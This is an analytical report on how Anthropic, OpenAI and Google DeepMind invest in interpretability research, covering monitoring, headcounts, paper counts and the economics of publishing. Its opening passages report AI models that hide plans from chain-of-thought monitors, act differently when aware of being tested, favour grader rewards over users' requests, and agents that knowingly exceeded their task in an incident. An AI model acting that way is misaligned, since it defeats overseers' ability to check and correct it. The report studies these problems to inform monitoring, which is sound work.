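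White-box monitoring becomes more valuable as a model's written reasoning becomes less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes down 90 per cent of its harmful plans and that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 95 per cent of those, or 85.5 per cent of all harmful plans. Adding a probe on the model's activations that catches 60 per cent of what the first monitor misses raises the total to 94.2 per cent, a gain of 8.7 points. If the model writes down only half its plans, the first monitor catches 47.5 per cent of the total and the same probe adds 31.5 points, more than three times as many as before.

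Even with the probe, the total in the second case is only 79 per cent, so white-box monitoring does not fully make up for the loss. The example also assumes that the probe works equally well on written and unwritten plans, which nobody has shown for real misbehaviour. Developers could also train models in ways that keep their reasoning readable.

Tests of behaviour are also becoming harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or overseen. That work also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user or OpenAI's leadership has asked for. Such a model may do well in a test because it has learned what the test rewards, and examining its activations is one of the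 few ways to find out whether this has happened.

### What best explains OpenAI's interest

Anthropic's money explains very little of the new funding and access. Its investment helped Goodfire grow, but Menlo Ventures led that round and B Capital led the next, so Goodfire could probably have raised the money without Anthropic. The researcher who most interested Altman had first worked on interpretability at OpenAI.

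Anthropic's example is a better explanation for the November programme. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, and Altman soon publicly made a similar promise. This is more specific evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's 2024 account, in which he named no companies or dates. But Altman was also under pressure from public alarm about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's programme gave outsiders less than he had promised. Anthropic's example also concerned outside scrutiny in general, and only Goodfire's part of the programme is mainly about interpretability. OpenAI's leaders were already talking to Goodfire in the summer, before Altman made his pledge.

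The incidents fit that timing best. The Information reports that the conversations took place while OpenAI's staff were struggling to explain what had happened. Altman might have wanted Goodfire anyway, as a business or for Cammarata's research, and OpenAI has not publicly given its reasons.

The incidents probably made an existing technical need urgent. They alone don't explain why OpenAI turned to an interpretability company, because it could have responded with better filters and stricter limits on internet access, which need no knowledge of activations. OpenAI had warned in November 2025, well before the incidents, that chains of thought might stop being reliable. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read in the agents' own words that the agents knew they were going beyond their task. But reading a model's stated reason doesn't reveal what in its training made that reason persuasive,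 and the next model might not state one. Goodfire's assignment, to monitor and debug training runs, is aimed at these problems.

Whether this counts as investment depends partly on terms that are not public. If OpenAI gives Goodfire money, computing power or staff time, it is investing in interpretability, although this does not amount to an internal programme because the researchers work for another company. OpenAI already had its own interpretability team, but had lost experienced members, including Mossing, to Anthropic. Goodfire could add to that team's work or stand in for people OpenAI has not replaced.

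If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have acquired the company's expertise along with its staff and software. Under the agreement, Goodfire keeps its platform and can use what its researchers learn about the method in work for other customers, within whatever limits OpenAI has set. OpenAI's own team will gain lasting expertise only if it learns to do this work itself. If it only receives the findings, OpenAI will have to hire Goodfire again for the next model.

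## How large is each developer's investment?

None of the three companies publishes a budget or a headcount for interpretability. Anthropic probably has the most people working on it, judging by its papers and how it describes the team. But the available staff figures cover all safety research, and they disagree so much that OpenAI comes last of the three in one estimate and first in another.

### Counting people

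Headcount is the most direct measure available of a developer's investment in interpretability, but it depends on who counts as working on the subject.

The most detailed public estimate is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts about 600 full-time-equivalent technical AI safety researchers worldwide. It estimates that Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

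Readers thought the numbers were too low. One believed that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another pointed out that the author's revisions kept adding people who had been in the field for years. This reader suggested that if the pattern continued, the true total could be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or about 900 to 1,200 people.

These figures can't be used to count interpretability researchers, because the dataset assigns each organisation a single category. It puts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, whatever they work on, and none of DeepMind's or OpenAI's, although both companies had interpretability teams. Anthropic accounts for a third of the 122 people in the category, but that share largely depends on the labelling.

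The dataset can't show growth at a single company either. It uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The author agreed that this made the early totals too high.

A much larger figure appeared in March 2026, when Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" in the Bloomberg Opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives the count as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

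OpenAI therefore has 15 safety researchers in one estimate and about 200 safety staff in another made less than a year and a half later. Growth is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The lower number is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of about 16 people working on what Fortune (2024) called "AGI safety" in August 2024, meaning research to stop future systems from causing catastrophic harm. The higher number has no published definition. Mentat notes that "safety" can include alignment researchers, policy staff and people who deal with product abuse.

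Percentages of a workforce are also a flawed measure because they change with the size of the whole company. Mentat adds that OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its staff in 2026. If it did so and kept the same 200 safety employees, their share would fall by almost half.

Headcounts can also miss people who contribute without being employees. In June 2026 Anthropic published SAE research by participants in its fellowship programme, who may not appear on a list of staff. Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models while working for Goodfire. The 2025 dataset lists 29 researchers at Goodfire, almost as many as it lists at DeepMind for all technical safety work, so a partner of that size could add a lot to a company's total effort.

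### Counting papers

The number of papers measures the research a company finishes and chooses to share. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides the best historical baseline. It covers safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the one category that fits it best. Of the 80 papers it found, 19 (24 per cent) were on mechanistic interpretability. Only research on improving human feedback had more, with 31.

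Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit it with "12 out of the 17 papers in this category", although their total is 19. They corrected the study after finding that faulty code had excluded some papers, so 17 is probably left over from the earlier version. If the correction only added two papers, Anthropic's share was between 63 per cent (12 of 19) and 74 per cent (14 of 19).

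The study's search method may have exaggerated Anthropic's lead. The study included papers that a company linked to on its website, and papers in an online archive that had certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team replied to *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post about the study. He found that the data missed about half of DeepMind's work in the field, including the papers on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, two of the team's main contributions that year.

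Oscar Delaney answered that neither search had found most of these papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. The study had also counted Anthropic's informal "Circuits Updates" because the company called them papers on its website, even though Anthropic (2023) did not expect to turn some of their contents into papers. Conmy named two DeepMind blog posts of similar quality that the study had left out.

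Conmy's additions change the result considerably:

| Papers and posts included | Anthropic | OpenAI and DeepMind together | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 papers for which the study gives Anthropic's count | 12 | 5 | 71% |
| With three missing DeepMind papers | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| With two DeepMind blog posts as well | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| With two more DeepMind papers, under a broader definition | 12 | 12 | 50% |

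Anthropic still has as many papers as its two rivals combined, so its lead in publications over this period looks real. But papers vary enormously in the work they require, so Anthropic may not have employed as many researchers as the other two combined. Stein-Perlman called counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality and misses valuable work in other forms.

Interpretability's 24 per cent share of the papers is also a poor measure of how much safety effort the companies devoted to it. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas a company might withhold research on resisting attacks because attackers could learn from it. If companies do this, interpretability would make up a larger share of the published papers than of all their safety research.

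### Six authors and twenty

Author lists seem to offer a way around this secrecy, since they name the people who did the work. Gao and colleagues' study of sparse models has six authors, all at OpenAI. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) has 20, all at Anthropic.

Anthropic's project appears to have been larger than OpenAI's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and used them in audits. They also released code, an interactive website, and NLAs trained for open models. That work needed engineers and auditors as well as people to develop the method. OpenAI's researchers worked with much smaller models and explained three circuits by hand.

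These author counts don't show that Anthropic's interpretability team was more than three times the size of OpenAI's. Some authors belong to other teams. Jacob Coxon, one of OpenAI's six, described his work at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years as pretraining research, in a post quoted in Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's 20, leads research on alignment. Other members of the interpretability teams may have spent those months on projects that appear in neither paper.

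An author list also doesn't show how long anyone worked. Three of Anthropic's 20 authors share credit as equal contributors, and some of the other 17 may have helped for only a few weeks. Dan Mossing wrote for both companies, so the lists of 6 and 20 authors include only 25 people.

Author counts can be a poor measure of a team's size. Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" listed 24 authors in October 2023, five of them marked as core contributors. If author counts measured staff, Anthropic's team would have shrunk by a sixth by May 2026. That is unlikely, because the team took on audits of new models over that period.

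Counting each person once across a year's papers gives a somewhat better estimate. OpenAI's four interpretability studies from 2025 have 19 author credits in total. Mossing accounts for four and Tom Dupré la Tour for two, so at most 15 people wrote them. The 2025 staffing estimate put OpenAI's entire technical safety staff at only 15 researchers. Either that estimate was too low, or many of these people worked on interpretability for only part of the year.

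### Website posts and free tools

The number of posts on a company's website measures how much work it presents to the public, not how much it does. Anthropic's website listed 35 interpretability posts in both May and December 2026, although its interpretability team kept working during that time.

The team had continued to publish, partly on a separate site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It posted its June 2026 notes there and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. A count of posts can also stay the same when new ones are added, if the company removes or reclassifies older ones.

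Comparisons with other teams are no easier. In December the website listed 231 posts across seven teams, including 50 for alignment and 38 for the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Interpretability accounted for 15 per cent, but a short announcement and the summary of a year-long project each count as one post. Alignment researchers also use interpretability tools, so some of their posts could belong to either team.

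Companies are also hard to compare because they use their websites differently. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compared 86 Anthropic posts and 59 OpenAI posts with 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts had fallen, but the author acknowledged that the company's product teams might simply have started publishing more. A reader then listed more than a dozen safety posts that the analysis had missed because Anthropic had published them only on its alignment site.

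Tool releases measure how much a company gives outsiders to work with. DeepMind is well ahead, with about 4,500 SAEs in the standard set of Gemma Scope 2 alone. But the totals depend on what counts as a separate SAE. The first Gemma Scope has 400, or 2,000 if one includes versions that differ only in how many features are active. DeepMind could also release more because Google already gives Gemma away, while Anthropic could have spent more on SAEs for Claude without releasing any.

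### Vacancies and computing power

In March 2026, the research group Epoch AI analysed job postings, which reflect the hiring a company plans. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). The analysis did not separate interpretability from other research.

Anthropic's higher percentage does not necessarily mean more research jobs. OpenAI's 21 chip-design vacancies were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 vacancies, roughly 50 of them in research. Anthropic would have needed more than 400 vacancies in total to have as many in research. Denain and Hutcheson also warned that one posting might lead to ten hires or none, and that 20 open roles could belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet.

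A job posting does not even guarantee that a position is open. Anthropic advertised for an interpretability research manager and noted in the posting that it had no such position open but was "actively growing" the team's research scientists and engineers. Someone counting postings would have recorded a nonexistent management vacancy and might have missed the team's growth.

Companies have published very little about how much computing power their interpretability experiments use. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 per cent of its computing power was for all of Superalignment's research, not just interpretability. Anthropic's published estimates were for transcoders on Gemma, not Claude. Of the three, only DeepMind has given a total for a major project, Gemma Scope, which used over a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3.

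Even a full computing budget would be a poor substitute for a headcount, because a team's computing costs can fall when it switches from SAEs to probes, or rise when it starts training NLAs, without any change in staff.

### The published figures

The figures below use different definitions, so they can't be added together or combined into a score.

| Measure and date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Source and definition |
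|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff | Not published | Not published | Not published | None |
| Interpretability budget | Not published | Not published | Not published | None |
| Technical safety researchers, 2025 | 40 | 15 | 30 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, full-time equivalents guessed from public information |
| Researchers on the safety of future AI, August 2024 | No figure | About 16 | No figure | Kokotajlo's estimate, reported by Fortune |
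| Safety staff, March 2026 | No separate figure | About 200 | No separate figure | Mentat's summary of Olson, with about 373 at four companies and no definition of safety |
| Interpretability papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | 12 of 17 | No separate figure | No separate figure | Delaney and colleagues, apparently before a correction that raised the total to 19 |
| Authors of one paper | 24 (2023), 20 (2026) | 6 (2025) | Not compared | Author lists, including people from other teams |
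| Interpretability posts, May and December 2026 | 35 both times | No comparable count | No comparable count | Anthropic's website |
| Research as a share of open roles, March 2026 | 12% | 7% | No figure | Denain and Hutcheson, all research |
| SAEs released for its own models | None for Claude | A set for GPT-2 small | Over 400 (2024), about 4,500 (2025) | Companies' releases, standard sets only |
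| Computing power for a major project | Not published for Claude | Not published | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute (2024) | Gemma Scope only |

Anthropic ranks first for papers, for technical safety researchers in 2025 and for the share of vacancies in research. DeepMind ranks first for SAEs. OpenAI ranks first for safety staff in 2026, with more than the other three companies in that count combined. Only the paper and SAE counts are specific to interpretability. The paper count is the better guide to the size of a company's research effort, because the SAE count depends heavily on whether the company has an open model to release SAEs for. But the paper count is more than two years old.

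### Narrow and broad definitions

Rankings also depend on what counts as interpretability. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts papers from 2025 into 14 kinds. A narrow count gives 80 papers: 33 on reverse engineering (working out the algorithm inside a model), 44 on SAEs and similar methods, and 3 that test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. Counting all 14 kinds gives 202, if no paper appears twice. The broader count adds papers on subjects such as steering, lie detectors, tracing behaviour to training data and comparisons with human brains.

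A company could therefore look six times as productive under the broadest definition as under the narrowest. Arb Research admitted that the category "isn't very conceptually clean". Headcounts also depend heavily on the definition. In its survey, Arb estimated that more than 500 people, mostly at the large developers, worked "in some sense" on adjusting models' behaviour through further training, which is close to the estimate of 600 researchers for the entire field.

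The definition of mechanistic interpretability can reverse the comparison between OpenAI's six authors and Anthropic's 20. OpenAI's sparse circuits paper clearly counts under a strict definition, but Anthropic's NLA paper does not, because NLAs only put activations into words. Both papers count under a broad definition, which makes Anthropic's project the larger.

The same difficulty applies to whole teams. In its advertisement, Anthropic described the interpretability team's mission as reverse engineering trained models and called the research one of its "core research bets". By December 2026 the team wrote on its web page that its early work had focused on mapping models' mechanisms and that it now increasingly applied its methods to understand how real models think and behave. DeepMind's team has made a similar change. A count using the strict definition could therefore show a decline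 at both companies even if nobody had left.

### What companies would have to disclose

Readers could tell which company has the largest interpretability team if each company reported its full-time equivalents working on interpretability on the same date, under a shared definition. The count should list fellows and contractors separately and include only the time people spend on interpretability. Reporting both a strict and a broad total would prevent a company from appearing to grow by renaming existing work.

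Comparing total investment would also require figures for each company's spending on interpretability salaries, computing power and outside partners, including anything OpenAI provides to Goodfire. Computing power should be measured in processor-hours as well as money, because Google uses its own chips and does not pay the prices its competitors do.

Annual figures going back to 2021 would be more useful than one year's total. They would show whether OpenAI's team recovered after the 2024 departures, and whether the new priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic came with fewer staff. They would also show whether spending at OpenAI and DeepMind rose after Anthropic's main results, although a rise alone would not prove that Anthropic caused it.

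Some of this information may become easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Illuminating the frontier* offered new measurements to give the public more insight into the development of advanced AI, and figures for staff and computing power by research area would fit well among them. In September 2026, Newton described the company as heading towards a stock-market listing, which would bring more financial disclosure. But companies usually report research and development spending as one total, so the cost of an interpretability team would be hidden by the much larger cost of training Claude.

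## Does free publication let rivals spend less on their own research?

Free publication saves rivals much of the cost of inventing a method, so in theory they could do less research of that kind. They still need skilled staff to use what they read, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept inventing methods while Anthropic published its own. There appears to be no direct evidence that any developer cut its interpretability budget because it could use Anthropic's papers.

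### Why companies underpay for research

A spillover is a benefit that one company's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Free-riding means relying on spillovers and spending less on one's own research. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) is the classic analysis of the problem. Sharing a discovery costs very little, so society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then the discoverer cannot earn back the cost of the research. If the discoverer charges for the discovery or keeps it secret, fewer people benefit.

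Arrow gives the example of a researcher who finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, and also an inventor who then decides to test related metals. No workable patent system could collect a fair payment from all of them.

Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. A company is likely to profit from such research only if it can stop others from using the results. Much of Anthropic's early interpretability work was basic research, including its experiments on superposition in tiny networks. Anthropic funded this work anyway and published the results freely.

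*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, applies similar reasoning to AI safety. It argues that companies probably do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and large spillovers.

Companies may also underinvest in safety for reasons unrelated to spillovers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the developer does not pay for the harm to the victims. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, and found that the supplier may spend too little on safety because it is not fully paid for the benefits. Both problems would remain if every company kept its research secret, so a small safety budget is not in itself a sign of free-riding.

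### Two companies and one method

Suppose two companies could each use a new interpretability method that costs 10 to develop (all numbers here are invented). Each company would spend 3 to apply the method and get a benefit worth 8.

A company that develops the method and applies it ends up with 8 − 13 = −5, so neither company would do this for the method alone. If one does it anyway and publishes, the other can hire a small team to apply the method and gain 8 − 3 = 5, which equals the publisher's loss. If a third company also applied the method, the three together would gain 5, but the publisher would still lose 5.

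Publication has not reduced the rival's research here, because the rival was never going to develop the method. Its spending has risen from nothing to 3. A company free-rides only if it would otherwise have paid to develop the method itself. If the method were worth 15 to each company, either would spend 13 to develop it alone and gain 2. But a company that expects its rival to publish can wait, spend only 3, and gain 12. If both companies wait, nobody develops the method.

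Publication encourages rivals to apply published methods instead of inventing their own. A rival's total research spending may rise or fall, depending on how much it would have invented without that help.

### Why rivals still need researchers

The example assumes that a company can apply a published method without having done any research in the field. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that this is often wrong, because a company's research both produces new findings and helps it to learn from other people's. Economists call this ability to learn absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 article *Absorptive Capacity* describes a model that can be simplified to

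$$K = R + a(R)\,(S + E)$$

Here $K$ is the knowledge a company gains, $R$ is its own research, $S$ is what its competitors reveal, and $E$ is what universities and other outsiders produce. The company can use a share $a(R)$ of outside knowledge, and that share grows with its own research.

Suppose that each unit of a company's research lets it use another 5 per cent of what others publish. If others publish nothing, each unit of research adds 1 unit of knowledge. If they publish 20 units, it adds 2, because the company also learns 1 unit from outside. If they publish 40, it adds 3. The company therefore gains more from its own research when others publish more.

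Cohen and Levinthal expected this effect to be strongest when outside knowledge is complex, builds on earlier findings and advances quickly, as it does in interpretability. OpenAI could read how Anthropic trained SAEs, but it still had to train its own for GPT-4 and find ways to stop most of the features from dying. A company with no one who understood SAEs would have struggled to do either.

Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers can increase an industry's research spending when learning is difficult enough. This is less likely if competitors' progress badly hurts a company's profits. AI developers compete fiercely, but interpretability had almost no commercial use for years, so a rival that adopted Anthropic's methods took little business from Anthropic.

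The theory may not fully apply to AI, since the 1990 article tested it on American manufacturers in the 1970s. Aghion and Jaravel (2015) also point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that even when spillovers lead companies to spend more on research, they can still spend less than would be best for society.

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) suggests that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. A 2020 draft drew on 800,000 publications by American public companies and the patents that cited them. Citations by rivals had grown faster than citations by the companies that did the research.

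On that evidence, Anthropic might be the company that cuts back on research. Its shift in December 2026 towards research with a quicker benefit is consistent with that, but the technical and safety reasons the team gave are a simpler explanation.

### What the publisher gets in return

In the first example, publishing makes sense only if it brings the company other benefits worth more than 5. Amodei has said interpretability helped Anthropic recruit, and a good reputation might also attract customers. Recruiting and reputation depend on outsiders being able to see the work, but customers who want a more reliable product may not care whether the method behind it is public.

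A company that publishes its research can also benefit when rivals improve on it. Anthropic, for example, used DeepMind's transcoders and preferred SAE design, which saved it work that it would otherwise have had to pay for.

A publisher may also benefit when its rivals' models become safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, could devastate the whole industry. If a rival's use of the method reduced that risk by an amount worth 6 to the publisher, the publisher would be better off publishing even if it gained no new recruits or customers.

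In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. They were mainly concerned that companies would neglect safety to release products first. They also noted that the pressure to be first is weaker when a company can profit from coming second, for instance by free-riding on the leader's research.

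Their reasoning can be applied to shared research. Suppose two companies could each develop a different method, and each method is worth 12 to a company that applies it. The costs are the same as before. The table gives one company's gain or loss:

| | Rival develops and publishes | Rival develops nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Company develops and publishes | 8 | −1 |
| Company develops nothing | 9 | 0 |

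Both companies are better off if both publish than if neither does. But whatever its rival does, each gains 1 more by developing nothing. Askell and colleagues wrote the condition for cooperating as

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

where $p$ is the probability that the rival cooperates, $a$ and $b$ are the top row of the table, and $c$ and $d$ are the bottom row. With these numbers the left side is $9p - 1$ and the right side is $9p$, so the condition fails however much the company trusts its rival. A few good recruits, if they were worth more than 1, would be enough to change the decision.

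Askell and colleagues also pointed out that companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did last time. They recommended joint safety research, within the limits of competition law. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have come fairly close to this by commenting on one another's drafts and building on one another's papers.

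### Did rivals leave the inventing to Anthropic?

OpenAI and DeepMind both published improved designs for SAEs within ten months of Anthropic's first SAE paper, and OpenAI later trained sparse models. This is evidence against strong free-riding, which would probably have led both companies to leave new methods to Anthropic and hire people to apply them.

The evidence better supports the prediction that publication encourages application. Meta used software from Anthropic's fellows to look for reasoning errors in Llama, and DeepMind built cross-layer transcoders, a method from Anthropic, for two Gemma models. Alibaba's SAEs used OpenAI's design. None of these companies had to invent the basic method it applied.

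Inventing and applying are harder to separate in practice than in the two-company example. OpenAI and DeepMind improved the SAE because they wanted to use it on large models. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's view that companies learn from others by doing research themselves.

Even so, both companies may have done some free-riding. They might have invented more if Anthropic had published nothing, but nobody can observe the research they would have done. Some savings would be harmless, since nobody needed to repeat Anthropic's failed attempt to train models without superposition.

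No publicly known document, such as an internal plan, directly shows that a rival cancelled a project because Anthropic was already publishing on the subject. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern about underinvestment on economic theory and other industries.

OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it was underinvesting in interpretability. This is consistent with free-riding, but the loss of Olah is a better explanation, and OpenAI did not mention Anthropic's publications as a reason. The lack of direct evidence is only a weak reason to think free-riding is rare, since a company would be unlikely to disclose it.

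### Would secrecy make rivals spend more?

In his 2025 essay, Amodei tried to change rivals' incentives by warning that Anthropic would use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. In the two-company example, this means a rival that does nothing could lose customers. Suppose applying the method costs the rival 3 and is worth only 2 to it. The rival would not apply the method for that benefit alone. But if doing nothing would lose it customers worth 4, applying the method leaves it with a loss of 1 instead of 4.

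But as long as Anthropic publishes its methods, a rival can respond to this threat by applying them, so it has no new reason to spend 10 on inventing a method. Anthropic's openness therefore works against Amodei's warning if the aim is to get rivals to do more basic research.

Secrecy could give a rival reason to do its own research. Suppose the method is again worth 8 to each company and costs 13 to develop and apply, and the first company keeps it secret and uses it to take customers worth 6 from its rival. If the rival develops and applies its own version, it keeps those customers at a net loss of 5. That is less than the 6 it would otherwise lose, so it pays the 13. The two companies then spend 26 in total for the same benefit they would have gained for 16 if the first had published. If the customers were worth only 4, the rival would accept losing them and leave its models unexamined.

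Withholding results can make rivals spend more, but much of the extra money goes to repeating earlier work. Amodei asked competitors to put more resources into interpretability, presumably because he wanted more faults found in more models, and secrecy is a poor way to achieve that.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Arrow observed that using information tends to reveal part of it, and that employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Golden Gate Claude showed every competitor that features could steer a commercial model, and Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic before leading DeepMind's team. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had discovered the use of SAEs "in parallel with others". If Anthropic had not published in 2023, rivals would still have learned most of the basic method, though Anthropic could have kept them from learning how well it worked on Claude.

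Keeping the papers secret would have hurt Anthropic too, because it could not have used them to attract recruits and outsiders would have had less to test and correct. Secrecy would also contradict Amodei's public position, reported by Lichtenberg, that this research is a public good.

For the most part, Anthropic has published its methods but kept Claude's weights and dictionaries private, so it can compete on how well it applies the methods. The disclosure rules Amodei proposed would support this kind of competition. He argued that they would let companies learn from one another and show the public which companies were behaving more responsibly.

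### Publishing results that could speed up AI

Some people worry that published interpretability research will help companies build more powerful models sooner. Nanda raised this concern in 2023, and it has become more concrete since then because Alibaba and Goodfire now use interpretability to change how models are trained.

Amodei's plan to profit from interpretability added to the worry. One critic of his essay complained that Anthropic was presenting a short-term advantage in capabilities as a safety measure. Another reader had doubted that interpretability would advance far enough to matter for capabilities, but thought Amodei's confidence might be a reason to reconsider.

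The case for publishing is that safety researchers everywhere can use and check the results. Many results also seem unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A way to detect deception, for example, mainly helps a developer find problems in a model. Other results could make the next model more capable, such as a way to choose better training data.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a company should keep secret every result that speeds up AI. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the pace for all of them, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of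 catastrophe.

If every company in the model immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, they all slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. No company can get ahead, so speed no longer wins customers. Each company's research also moves all of them forward, so each has to take full account of the danger it adds.

Real publication falls well short of this. Gan notes that companies publish late and keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race again. Gan also notes that foreign rivals can read the papers. A single company that publishes one useful result while keeping the rest of its capability research secret may simply help everyone go faster. The model supports the narrower point that secrecy also has a drawback, because it gives one company a lead that others will try to close.

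Gan's model shows how companies might respond to better safety research, though it does not cover the publication of safety findings, which Gan says would have different effects. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies did not change speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the model, the companies respond by moving more computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Even a purely defensive interpretability result could therefore lead companies to speed up somewhat, though in this case most of the safety benefit would remain.

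A developer can also share a result with a few people before deciding whether to publish it. Askell and colleagues pointed to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019 while giving a small number of research partners access. This is harder to do with interpretability because the partners who most need a new way to find faults in powerful models are other leading developers, who are also best able to use it to build stronger models.
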